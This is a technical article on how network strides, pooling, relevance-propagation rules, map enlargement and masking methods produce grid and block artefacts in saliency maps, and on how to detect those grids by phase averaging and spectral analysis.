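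The first convolution of ResNet-50 has stride 2, and there is no layer between it and the image to smooth the grid it puts into the gradient. Its filters are 7 pixels wide with three pixels of padding, so each filter applies four weights to odd-numbered pixels along each axis and three to even-numbered pixels. VGG-16 instead begins with two stride-1 convolutions, which can weaken or strengthen any grid pattern in the gradient from its first pooling layer.

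### The condition for an even gradient

The filter (1, 2, 1) with stride 2 has no grid. Pixels at one phase receive 1 + 1 and those at the other receive 2. In general, a constant incoming gradient stays constant exactly when

$$R_0 = R_1 = \dots = R_{s-1}.$$

Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya, in *Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts*, take this condition from the theory of signal-processing systems that change their sampling rate. They had to add a requirement on the biases for layers that enlarge feature maps. The gradient of a convolution with respect to its input does not contain the biases, so the condition is enough here without that requirement.

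The condition has an equivalent form in terms of frequencies. The frequency response of a filter describes how strongly it passes a wave of $f$ cycles per pixel:

$$H(f) = \sum_m w_m e^{-2\pi i f m}.$$

At a multiple of $1/s$, say $f = q/s$, the exponential factor is the same for all weights that share a phase. The sum then collapses to

$$H(q/s) = \sum_{r=0}^{s-1} R_r \, e^{-2\pi i q r / s},$$

which is the discrete Fourier transform of the phase sums. The phase sums are equal exactly when this transform vanishes for $q = 1, \dots, s-1$, so the filter must block every wave whose frequency is a multiple of $1/s$, except the constant one. With a stride of 2, this leaves a single frequency to check, one half, where the wave alternates from pixel to pixel and $H(1/2) = w_0 - w_1 + w_2 - \dots$. For (1, 1, 1) this is 1, and for (1, 2, 1) it is 0.

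A two-dimensional filter with stride 2 has four phase sums for each input channel, so it must satisfy three equations per channel to make them equal. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters over three colour channels, which makes 576 equations. The imbalances of different filters may cancel for one class score, but only satisfying all 576 equations guarantees an even result for every constant incoming gradient. Another reason training rarely produces this balance, according to Odena and colleagues, is that it would considerably restrict the filters and reduce the network's capacity.

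Blurring before subsampling satisfies the condition whatever the trained weights are. The frequency responses of successive filters multiply, so the combined filter blocks every frequency that the blur blocks. The simplest suitable blur is a box of $s$ equal weights. In the backward pass, it sums $s$ neighbouring values, which include each phase once, so the total is the same wherever the box starts. For example, with the values 2, 1, 2, 1 and a box of two, every total is 3.

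In *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*, Kinoshita and Kiya add this box to a network as a fixed layer before each strided convolution. Applying the box repeatedly turns (1, 1) into the smoother filters (1, 2, 1) and then (1, 3, 3, 1). To test the layer, they sent a constant gradient back through the second convolution of a small network. The result was a checkerboard without the fixed layer and flat with it.

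The layer also improved accuracy in all four networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The small network's accuracy rose from 58.5% to as much as 67.1%, and ResNet-101's from 85.2% to 86.3%. They trained without augmentation (the usual shifted and mirrored copies of the images), which probably made accuracy easier to improve. An even gradient does not guarantee a better classifier, however. In an experiment by Sugawara and colleagues that did use augmentation, a separate box layer raised the error from 10.05% to 10.65%, while building the box into the strided filters lowered it to 9.35%.

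Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, arrived at the same kind of filter while trying to stop small shifts of an image from changing the network's output. Zhang replaced a strided convolution with a stride-1 convolution, a rectifier, and then a blur combined with subsampling. The three blurs, (1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), all meet the condition, and the last has phase sums of 8 and 8. To save computation, Zhang left the first strided convolution of the ResNets unblurred, so these "anti-aliased" ResNets can still have a 2-pixel grid in their gradients.

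Arya and colleagues show the effect of blurring in B-cos networks, whose built-in attribution maps multiply the image by the linear map the network applied to it. Any grid in that linear map therefore appears in the attribution map. When they replaced the strided convolutions of their chest X-ray networks with stride-1 convolutions and blurred subsampling, the grid disappeared. They also tried a sharper filter that removes nearly everything above the highest frequency the smaller feature map can represent. An even gradient requires much less filtering. The box (1, 1) blocks the frequency one half completely but still passes 71% of the amplitude at one quarter, the limit for a stride of 2.

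A filter with equal phase sums can still produce a blocky map, because the incoming gradient is rarely constant. Suppose three neighbouring outputs have gradients 4, 8 and 4. With stride 2, the box filter (1, 1) turns them into 4, 4, 8, 8, 4, 4, which is a row of 2-pixel blocks. The filter (1, 2, 1) gives 4, 8, 12, 16, 12, 8, 4, which rises and falls in equal steps. In two dimensions, the box filter therefore produces small squares instead of a checkerboard. Stacking five box-filter layers would give squares 32 pixels wide, although the convolutions of a real network would blur their edges.

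### Filter widths divisible by the stride

Common advice is to choose a filter width that is a multiple of the stride, so that each phase has the same number of weights, $k/s$. For filters with equal weights, such as average pooling, this is enough to meet the condition. With a stride of 2, for example, the filter (1, 1, 1, 1) has phase sums of 2 and 2.

For trained filters, a width divisible by the stride is neither sufficient nor necessary to avoid a grid. At stride 2, the filter (1, 2, 3, 4) has a suitable width but produces a grid because its phase sums are unequal, at 4 and 6. The 2×2 filter with one negative weight in *Smooth Deep Saliency* by Herdt and colleagues also has a suitable width and produces a grid. The filter (1, 2, 1) produces no grid, although its width is not divisible by 2.

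Divisibility does remove a bias towards particular phases. If the weights are random and independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the variance of a phase sum is proportional to the number of weights in it. For a 3×3 filter with stride 2, the typical sizes of the four phase sums have the ratio 2 : 1.4 : 1.4 : 1, and the strongest phase is the same in every such network. For a 4×4 filter with the same stride, all four typical sizes are equal. Each filter is still unbalanced, but different filters favour different phases, so the imbalances tend to average out in a map that combines many filters. This agrees with Odena and colleagues' observation that artefacts remained but seemed milder in image generators with filters 4 wide and stride 2.

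### When three quarters of the positions get nothing

The 1×1 filter with stride 2, which skips three positions in four, has phase sums of $w$, 0, 0 and 0. These are equal only if $w = 0$, in which case the filter's output doesn't depend on its input.

The original ResNet-50 has such filters at the start of its second, third and fourth groups. He, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* that the block that shrinks the feature map has two parallel paths, a main path of three convolutions and a shortcut, and that both begin with a 1×1 filter of stride 2. Both filters read the same quarter of the positions, so the values at the other three quarters have no effect on later layers.

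Two changes reduce the loss. The first moves the stride of the main path to its 3×3 convolution, which reads every position. This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.21% to 76.66% in tests by He and colleagues. The second puts 2×2 average pooling in front of the shortcut's filter, which then has stride 1. This raised accuracy from 76.87% to 77.16% in a network that already had the first change and a redesigned first layer. The gains suggest that the unread positions held some useful information, but that the network could get most of it elsewhere.

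PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* includes the first change but not the second. Its main path has a 3×3 filter with stride 2 and one position of padding, so each window is centred on an even-numbered position. If all nine weights are 1, the main path gives a gradient of 1 to positions whose row and column are both even, 2 where only one of them is even, and 4 where both are odd. The shortcut reaches only the positions where both are even, where the main path's gradient is smallest. A shortcut weight of 1 changes the four values from 1, 2, 2, 4 to 2, 2, 2, 4, which halves the ratio of largest to smallest. Trained weights can have either sign, so in a real network the gradients from the two paths may also offset each other.

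The other shortcuts in a ResNet, those within a group, pass their input on unchanged, so they also carry any grid in the gradient down unchanged, while the convolutions beside them spread the gradient to neighbouring positions in the feature map. At the start of group 2, neighbouring positions are 4 image pixels apart, so a grid covering a quarter of the positions repeats every 8 pixels. The wider filters below fill in most of its gaps before it reaches the image. The gradient for a hidden-layer map does not pass through those filters, and Herdt and colleagues found that checkerboard noise dominated their hidden-layer maps.

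In *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) came across a side effect of the fixed grid. They reconstructed animal photographs from the activations of a ResNet-50, either by gradient descent on the pixels or with a GAN generator, and used a second network to measure how well each reconstruction matched the original. For activations from group 2, plain gradient descent scored higher than the generator when the second network was ResNet-34 (a cosine similarity of 0.931 against 0.878), but lower when it was VGG-19, which has no strided convolutions (0.670 against 0.716). If two networks are insensitive to the same positions, noise at those positions has little effect on the score. The two ResNets share other features, so the grid may not explain the whole reversal, but a network with the same strides is clearly a poor choice for measuring grid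 noise.

### Max pooling and average pooling

*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) splits the gradient into constant factors from convolutions and input-dependent factors from rectifiers and max pooling. The convolution factors are constant because a convolution uses the same weights in the backward pass for every image.

Suppose a layer pools the row 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6, 1, 8 with windows 2 wide and stride 2. The maxima are 5, 7, 6 and 8. If the incoming gradient is 1 for each window, max pooling sends back 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, while average pooling sends back ½ everywhere. The max-pooling gradient has exactly one non-zero value in each window, but its position changes with the image, so the pattern looks like irregular speckle in a map. Odena and colleagues noticed a fine pattern of this kind, less organised than the regular checkerboards beside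 it, and attributed it to max pooling. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found that max pooling strongly amplifies high frequencies in the gradient.

Overlapping windows add a regular grid to the speckle. The max pooling in ResNet-50 uses windows 3 wide with stride 2, so every other position lies in two windows. If each position in a window is equally likely to hold the maximum, shared positions receive an average gradient of 2/3 along a row, and unshared ones receive 1/3. In two dimensions the averages are 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, the same proportions as for a 3×3 filter of ones. Smooth feature maps probably make the difference larger, because on a slope the maximum lies at one end of the window, and the ends are the shared positions. The grid may be hard to see in one map but obvious in an average over many images. Average pooling with the same windows would produce the grid in every map, because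 the window width of 3 is not divisible by the stride of 2.

The equal-sum condition does not apply to the speckle. Sugawara and colleagues exclude max pooling because they treat its artefacts as a different kind. Kinoshita and Kiya also leave it out, arguing that replacing it with strided convolution hardly changes a network's performance, but two equally accurate networks can have very different gradients.

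Blurring only partly helps. Zhang splits max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position with stride 1 and then keeping only every $s$-th result. The blur goes between them. For the input 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ordinary pooling with windows of 2 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the input by one position changes the output to 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the two outputs are much closer: 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. In the backward pass, the blur spreads the gradient evenly over all the stride-1 windows, which removes the preference for particular phases. The speckle remains because each window still passes its share of the gradient to only its largest input.

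Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, removed the maximum as well. They used a VGG network to generate sequences of images that should have moved smoothly from a picture to a shifted copy of it, but the sequences contained obvious aliasing. All the convolutions in VGG have stride 1, so they blamed the 2×2 max pooling. They replaced it with the square root of the blurred squared activations, $\sqrt{g * x^2}$, where $g$ is a smooth 6×6 window, and most of the artefacts disappeared. This pooling sends every position under the window a share of the gradient proportional to its activation and the window's weight there. Because they replaced the maximum and widened the window at the same time, the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

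In ResNet-50, integrated gradients retain the speckle even though they average the gradient over many versions of the image, at least if the baseline is a uniform image. The network's only max pooling comes straight after the first convolution, its normalisation and a rectifier. Along the path from a uniform baseline to the photograph, the differences between neighbouring outputs of that convolution all grow by the same factor, so away from the border the same position in each pooling window has the largest value at every step.

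## How relevance propagation, class activation maps and occlusion produce blocks

A plain gradient map shows a grid only if the gradient contains one. Relevance propagation, class activation maps and occlusion can add blocks because they compute one number for a whole group of pixels and then divide or copy it among them. The outline of the group can show up in the map even if the pixels inside it affect the network's output very differently.

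### Relevance propagation

The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides relevance in proportion to activation times weight, becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because their sum is the denominator. The positive-contribution rule, also called the $z^+$ rule, avoids this by keeping only the positive weights, $w^+ = \max(0, w)$:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+} R_k.$$

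*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derived this rule. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) shows that the rule is a special case of the "alpha-beta" rule and equivalent to the one used in Excitation Backprop.

The flat rule ignores both weights and activations. If the window of unit $k$ has $n_k$ inputs, each gets the same share:

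$$R_i = \sum_{k \,:\, i \in \text{window } k} \frac{R_k}{n_k}.$$

The windows of a filter 3 wide with stride 3 do not overlap. If one window has relevance 6 and activations (0, 5, 0), and the filter's middle weight is positive, the positive-contribution rule gives (0, 6, 0) and the flat rule gives (2, 2, 2). If the next window has relevance 3, the flat rule gives (1, 1, 1), whatever the pixel values. In two dimensions, the flat rule produces a mosaic of 3×3 squares. These squares are a method artefact, because the flat rule would give all three pixels in a window the same score even if the filter had weights (0, 1, 0) and used only the middle pixel.

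The positive-contribution rule can also produce squares. For activations (5, 5, 5) and equal positive weights, it gives (2, 2, 2), as the flat rule does. Readers therefore can't tell from squares over a plain wall or a cloudless sky which rule the software used.

The 2015 paper also derived two rules that fall between these extremes. The $w^2$ rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, so a filter (1, 2, 1) splits a relevance of 6 into (1, 4, 1) in every window, and a small repeated pattern replaces the plain square. The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule, designed for pixels, takes account of the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. If the range is −5 to 5 and the weights are equal and positive, the rule subtracts the lowest value from each pixel, which turns (0, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 5). The same relevance of 6 is then split into (1.5, 3, 1.5), so the square is fainter but still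 present.

### Why people use flat rules in low layers

A pixel value of 0 may mean black or mid-grey, depending on the preprocessing, but the basic and positive-contribution rules give such a pixel no relevance in either case. One reason to use a flat rule is that it ignores the pixel value. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) lists the flat rule's invariance to translations of the input among its advantages.

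Another reason is noise. In a deep network with rectifiers, applying the basic rule in every layer gives the same speckled map as gradient times input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) recommends the $\gamma$ rule for the lower convolutions. This rule multiplies positive weights by $1 + \gamma$, so it approaches the positive-contribution rule as $\gamma$ grows. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) used $\gamma = 0.25$ in layers 1 to 17 of a network and $\gamma = 0$ in layers 18 to 35, because the first layers need the most protection from noise.

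Relevance propagation therefore usually applies different rules to different layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a basic or lightly stabilised rule for the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule for the convolutions, and the flat or $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule at the input. Using the positive-contribution rule everywhere gives a clean map, but the map is nearly the same for "dog" and "cat" when both animals are in the picture.

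They also measured the effect of adding the flat rule at the input layer, as the table shows. Their score is the share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box, weighted so that small objects count more. A uniform map scores 1.

| Network | Rule in the convolutions | Without flat rule | With flat rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | positive contributions only | 1.704 | 1.704 |
| VGG-16 | negative contributions also counted | 1.797 | 1.902 |
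| CaffeNet | positive contributions only | 2.664 | 2.598 |
| CaffeNet | negative contributions also counted | 2.475 | 2.716 |

The flat rule helped only when combined with a rule that also counts negative contributions. Small blocks barely change a bounding-box score, since spreading relevance over a few neighbouring pixels rarely moves it out of the box.

A rule that produces smooth maps can still do badly in tests that alter pixels. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the class score fell. The positive-contribution rule, despite its smooth maps, did worst of five settings on both ImageNet and a set of photographs of places. Each setting used one rule for all the basic layers, so the result is only weak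 evidence about using the rule in the low layers alone.

In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) deliberately produced coarse maps by choosing a cut-off layer below which they ignored the weights and spread relevance evenly over the receptive fields. They suggest using a coarse map to find suspicious tissue on a medical slide and a fine one to check which details the classifier used. For photographs of chairs, their finer maps showed that an older type of classifier relied mostly on the chair's structure, which was hard to see in the coarse maps.

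### What overlap and shortcuts change

The flat rule produces clean squares only when windows do not overlap. With a filter 3 wide and stride 1, a single relevance of 6 becomes 2, 2, 2, and a second such layer turns this into ⅔, 1⅓, 2, 1⅓, ⅔, which peaks in the middle and falls off towards the edges.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues extended the flat rule through all the convolution and pooling layers of VGG-16. The map then highlighted one general region instead of details such as fur, and closely resembled a class activation map. The window sizes determine the width of the map's spots. A flat window of width $k$ over units $S$ pixels apart adds $(k^2 - 1)S^2/12$ to a spot's variance. Adding these variances over the network's thirteen convolutions and five pooling layers gives a standard deviation of about 28 pixels. The final units are 32 pixels apart, so neighbouring spots merge.

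When the stride is larger than 1 and the windows overlap unevenly, the flat rule produces the same kind of checkerboard that a filter of equal weights produces in a gradient. In the first layer of ResNet-50, some pixels lie in 16 windows and others in 9. CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, begins with 11×11 filters of stride 4, and its pixels lie in 9, 6 or 4 windows. A flat rule in the first layer turns these counts into a grid with a period of 2 pixels in ResNet-50 and 4 in CaffeNet, whatever the image or the weights.

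ResNets add another grid where a residual block shrinks the feature map. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance there between the shortcut and the main path in proportion to the size of their outputs. Suppose each output position has relevance 4 and each path gets 2. The shortcut's 1×1 filter with stride 2 sends its whole share to one position in every 2×2 square. If the main path's 3×3 filter uses the flat rule, it gives that position 0.22 and the others 0.44, 0.44 and 0.89. The first position then has a total of 2.22, five times the relevance of its neighbours along the row and column. The architecture determines where this peak falls, but its strength depends on the rule for dividing relevance.

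Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, attribute artefacts in ResNet relevance maps to this step, particularly when the two paths return relevance of different magnitudes. They rescale each path so that it passes down the same total relevance it received, and write that this prevents the artefacts. Rescaling changes how much relevance each path carries but not where that relevance goes, so a weaker grid should remain in the hidden layers, even if the convolutions below blur it before it reaches the image.

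The last processing step can add edges that are unrelated to any stride in the network. Otsuki and colleagues round their finished map to eight levels, which creates plateaus with hard borders. In their tests, rounding raised the difference between the insertion and deletion scores from 0.376 to 0.510. These scores measure how fast the output rises or falls as pixels are restored or removed in order of attribution, so a map with artificial edges can score better than the same map without them.

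### Enlarging a class activation map

Each of the 49 values in a class activation map from the last layer of ResNet-50 covers 1,024 pixels of the image. If the software copies the value to all of those pixels, it produces a square 32 pixels wide.

Bilinear interpolation instead mixes the four nearest values according to their distance. Suppose that one cell has value 1 and all the others 0. At a horizontal distance $d_x$ and vertical distance $d_y$ from the centre of the drawn cell, both below 32 pixels, the enlarged map has the value

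$$v = \left(1 - \frac{|d_x|}{32}\right)\left(1 - \frac{|d_y|}{32}\right).$$

This is a soft blob 64 pixels wide at its base, twice the width of the cell. The part above half the maximum is a rounded diamond 32 pixels across, and neither outline comes from the image.

People often draw a contour around the warm region, but interpolation makes it look more precise than it is. Between a cell of value 1 and a neighbour of value 0, a threshold of 0.5 puts the contour 16 pixels from the warm cell's centre. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 moves it 8 pixels outwards. The contour can pass smoothly around a dog's ear even though the map contains no information finer than the cells.

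The raw map, before enlargement, shows the cell size directly. If only the enlarged array is available, the cell size can be measured from the slope along a row. Bilinear interpolation keeps the slope constant between cell centres, so the slope changes only at the centres, which are 32 pixels apart.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that resolution causes these blocks. They compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 photographs. The networks were ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers or related models, which use attention to exchange information between parts of the image. Grad-CAM maps of one transformer, Swin-B, had visible square blocks. Swin computes attention inside square windows that shift from layer to layer, so the windows were an obvious possible cause.

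The comparison ruled out both Grad-CAM's weighting formula and Swin's shifted windows as the cause of the blocks. Grad-CAM++, which weights the feature maps by a different formula, had the same block edges as Grad-CAM. PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S have no shifted windows, yet their maps were at least as blocky as Swin's. All three networks end in a 7×7 map that the software enlarges by a factor of 32. The spacing of the edges also fits this enlargement better than it fits Swin's windows, which are 7 units wide and would put edges 28, 56 or 112 pixels apart in the first three stages. In the last stage, a single window covers the whole map.

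The evidence consists of example images, with no measurement of the edges. Nishankar and colleagues also place the edges at the cell boundaries. That is correct for copied values, but their ordinary maps used bilinear interpolation, which puts the creases through the cell centres, half a cell away. This offset doesn't weaken the case for resolution as the cause, but it matters when lining up a smooth map with a predicted grid.

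### Why coarse maps score well

In the Pointing Game, a common test of localisation, a map scores a hit if its highest pixel lies inside the object's bounding box. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 and 1.00 on Swin-B and MaxViT-S. But the boxes in this set cover 59% of the image on average, so even a random point usually scores a hit, and a blob near the middle almost certainly does.

Nishankar and colleagues then measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact silhouette. Grad-CAM's scores fell to 0.58, 0.51 and 0.60 on the same three networks, where a random map would score 0.18. Coarse cells explain only part of the drop, since methods that work at full resolution scored no higher than 0.58 on any network. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

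Resolution also distorts measures of how concentrated a map is. The benchmark included such a measure, and Nishankar and colleagues warn that a coarse method can appear more selective just because its units are larger.

### Reading an earlier layer

Taking the class activation map from an earlier layer makes the blocks smaller. In ResNet-50, they are 16 pixels wide after group 3 and 8 pixels wide after group 2.

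Computing Grad-CAM at an earlier layer weakens the map's link to the class score. ResNet-50 computes the class score $S$ by averaging each feature map $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer over its $Z$ positions, then adding up the averages with weights $w_k$ and a bias $b$. The gradient at that layer is therefore $w_k/Z$ at every position, and the Grad-CAM map, before its negative values are removed, sums exactly to $S - b$. At an earlier layer, the same feature can raise the score in one place and lower it in another. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, so if they are 1 and −1, the feature disappears from the map even though the network used it in both places.

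Averaging has the advantage of keeping a checkerboard in the hidden-layer gradient out of the Grad-CAM map, because it reduces the gradient to a single weight per feature map. HiResCAM, a variant, multiplies gradient and activation position by position, which avoids the cancellation caused by averaging but lets the checkerboard through. Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave very similar results. This would be expected if they applied both methods to the last convolutional layer, where the gradient is the same at every position, but it may not hold for earlier layers.

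Earlier layers also respond to simpler features. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, computed Grad-CAM at four stages of a small network that recognises hand signs. The first-stage map highlighted every contour in the picture, whether or not it belonged to the hand. The third had sharp peaks on individual fingers, and the fourth had a single region over the fingers and palm. The fourth-stage map is 14×14, which is too coarse to show the difference between the two signs that the network confused most often.

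Grad-CAM++ produced a sharper map than Grad-CAM in this study, but not a more accurate one. It drew tight patches around the fingers, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Grad-CAM had better scores for both deletion (0.081 against 0.110, where lower is better) and insertion (0.888 against 0.774). Both methods beat a random ordering of pixels, but this is an easy control because random deletion leaves scattered pixels of the hand in view, whereas a coarse map removes the hand in large pieces. Random blocks 16 pixels wide would have been a fairer comparison.

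### Occlusion and other masks

An occlusion map has a grid even if the network has no strides. Suppose a network returns the brightness of pixel 4 in a row numbered from 0, and that brightness is 1. We slide a black mask 4 pixels wide along the row, assign each drop in the output to all the pixels under the mask, and average the scores where masks overlap. With a step of 4, pixels 4 to 7 each score 1. With a step of 2, pixels 2 to 7 score ½, ½, 1, 1, ½, ½. The smaller step narrows the blocks to 2 pixels but widens the highlighted patch to 6, even though the output depends on only one pixel.

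The step $t$ generally sets the width of the blocks, and the mask width $m$ sets the blur. If $m$ is a multiple of $t$, a single important pixel produces a patch $2m - t$ pixels wide. A step of 1 removes the blocks but leaves most of the blur, which is why Nyiri and Gibaru say that masking methods cannot resolve single pixels.

Smaller steps require many more runs of the network. A mask 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image needs 49 runs with a step of 32, 625 with a step of 8, and 37,249 with a step of 1. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, occlusion took 11 seconds per image on average, compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM, so a coarse step is very tempting.

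A mask and step of 32 pixels are a particularly bad choice for ResNet-50 because the occlusion map then has the same 7×7 grid of squares as a Grad-CAM map enlarged by copying, and a reader could mistake the shared edges for independent confirmation. This step also places every mask at the same phase of the network's 32-pixel grid, so the map cannot show whether the network responds differently at other phases. With a step of 12, the phase changes from mask to mask and repeats every 96 pixels. Any unevenness in the network could then appear as a slow ripple, though probably a faint one, because a large mask covers many phases at once.

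RISE, another masking method, hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's output. Each mask starts as a small grid that the software enlarges. If the software fills a square of pixels with each cell's value and puts the squares in the same place each time, every mask is constant within each square, so the averaged map shows the same squares. Shifting each mask by a random number of pixels would prevent this.

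LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Every pixel in a patch gets the same score. The patches are irregular, and a segmentation program draws their borders along edges in the photograph. A sharp outline around the dog's head in a LIME map is therefore no evidence that the network responds to that outline.

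The table lists the patterns to expect, with values for the torchvision ResNet-50 on a 224-pixel image where they depend on the network.

| Method | Period to expect | Source of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels, often strongest at 2 | The network's strides and trained weights |
| LRP, positive-contribution rule | The same periods, broken up by image texture | Windows and strides, together with the activations |
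| LRP, flat rule in the first layer | 2 pixels | Uneven overlap of windows that share relevance equally |
| LRP through the shortcuts of shrinking blocks | 8, 16 or 32 pixels | Positions from the architecture, strength from the rule that divides relevance |
| Grad-CAM at the last layer, copied values | 32 pixels, with hard edges | Enlargement of the 7×7 map |
| Grad-CAM at the last layer, bilinear | 32 pixels, with creases at the drawn cell centres | Interpolation of the 7×7 map |
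| Grad-CAM after group 3 or group 2 | 16 or 8 pixels | Enlargement of a finer map |
| Occlusion | The step of the mask | The mask settings |
| RISE with fixed cell borders | The width of a mask cell | The mask settings |
| LIME | None; irregular patches | The segmentation of the image |

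## Checking whether the pattern follows the grid or the image

The bars of a fence can have the same spacing as a network's strides, and in most maps the patterns from the grid and the object overlap, so a reader has to separate them before interpreting either. One way is to collect many maps and look for patterns that stay at the same positions relative to the grid in all of them. Another is to shift the photograph by a few pixels and see whether the pattern moves with it.

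### Averaging by phase

To measure a grid with period $P$, average the sizes of all scores that share a phase $r$:

$$A_r = \text{mean of } |M_j| \text{ over all pixels } j \text{ with } j \bmod P = r.$$

Take a row of eight scores, 2, 1, 2, 1, 6, 3, 2, 1, and a period of 2. The even-numbered pixels (counting from 0) have the scores 2, 2, 6 and 2, with a mean of 3. The odd-numbered pixels have 1, 1, 3 and 1, with a mean of 1.5. Dividing each score by the mean for its phase gives

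$$\tfrac23,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac23,\ 2,\ 2,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac23.$$

The alternation is gone, and the fifth and sixth pixels form an object three times as strong as its background.

Subtracting the phase means would leave −1, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 3, 1.5, −1, −0.5, which still alternates. Dividing by them works better because a strided layer multiplies the incoming gradient by its phase sums, so the grid is strongest where the gradient is largest.

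The method assumes that the content is not aligned to the grid. Suppose a network has no grid and produces the row 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, where the 3 marks an object one pixel wide at an even position. The phase means are 1.5 for even positions and 1 for odd ones, so dividing by them creates a grid by turning the flat background into 0.67, 1, 0.67, 1.

Using many images protects against this, as long as their objects fall at all phases. Longer grid periods need more images. A 224-pixel map has 12,544 pixels at each phase of a 2-pixel grid but only 49 at each phase of a 32-pixel grid, so one large object can dominate the 32-pixel result. A thousand maps provide 49,000 pixels at each phase of the 32-pixel grid.

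Slow trends across the image cause a subtler error, which using more images does not remove. If scores rise steadily from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, the last phase of a 32-pixel period has a mean 0.14 higher than the first, even though the scores contain no repeating pattern. Photographs with the sky at the top and the subject lower down could easily produce such a trend. Dividing each map by its own running average over exactly one period, before averaging by phase, corrects for this. A window of that length contains every phase once, so the grid does not affect the running average.

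A useful control is to repeat the calculation with a period that no layer has, such as 27 pixels. The phase means should then be nearly flat. If they vary as much as they did at 32 pixels, the variation at 32 is not evidence of a grid.

### Spectral peaks

A Fourier transform can find a grid without a list of periods to try. It measures how strongly the map contains a wave of $f$ cycles per pixel:

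$$\hat M(f) = \sum_j M_j \, e^{-2\pi i f j}.$$

A pattern that repeats exactly every $P$ pixels contributes only at frequencies that are multiples of $1/P$. In the row of eight scores, the value at frequency one half is the sum of the even-numbered scores minus the sum of the odd-numbered ones, 12 − 6 = 6. Dividing each score by its phase mean reduces this value to 0.

On a map 224 pixels wide, the five strides of ResNet-50 correspond to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 cycles across the image. A 32-pixel grid can also produce peaks at the other multiples of 7. A peak at 21 cycles fits a 32-pixel grid but not a 16-pixel one, which can produce peaks only at multiples of 14. An object in the image broadens these peaks because it strengthens the grid in only one part of the map.

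$\hat M(f)$ is a complex number whose angle gives where the wave starts. For a grid at fixed phases, this angle is the same in every image, so one should average the complex values over the images before taking the magnitude. Contributions from image content have varying angles and tend to cancel. Averaging the magnitudes instead would also preserve irregular fine detail, such as the speckle from max pooling, which has no fixed phase but can give a map a lot of high-frequency energy without a regular grid.

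*Resolving Representation Ambiguity in Feedforward Novel View Synthesis Transformer via Semantic-Spatial Decoupling* (2026) proposes a single number for the strength of a grid. The study concerns networks that generate new views of a scene, and its Grid Artifact Score compares the energy of medium and fine waves in two sets of directions:

$$\mathrm{GAS} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{E_{\text{axis}}}{E_{\text{diag}}},$$

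where $E_{\text{axis}}$ counts waves that run horizontally or vertically and $E_{\text{diag}}$ counts diagonal ones. On 128 synthetic backgrounds, the score rose steadily with the strength of an added grid. Adding white noise changed it by less than 0.12 decibels.

The score works well for the grid of a 3×3 filter of ones with stride 2, which gives gradients of 4, 2, 2 and 1. This grid has a horizontal and a vertical wave, each of amplitude 0.75, and a diagonal wave of only 0.25. The score works less well for other grids, such as that of the 2×2 filter of Herdt and colleagues, whose weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1 produce all three waves at equal strength. The score also ignores the period, so the window frames of a building could raise it. Peaks at the predicted frequencies are more specific evidence of a grid.

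In their benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues noticed a fine texture in the Swin transformer's gradient maps that seemed to line up with its attention windows, but they reported it only as a visual impression. Checking specific frequencies could also settle this question. The 28-pixel windows of Swin's first stage correspond to 8 cycles across the image, while the network's strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels produce peaks only at multiples of 7 cycles. A consistent peak at 8 cycles would therefore be evidence that the windows cause the texture.

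### Blank images

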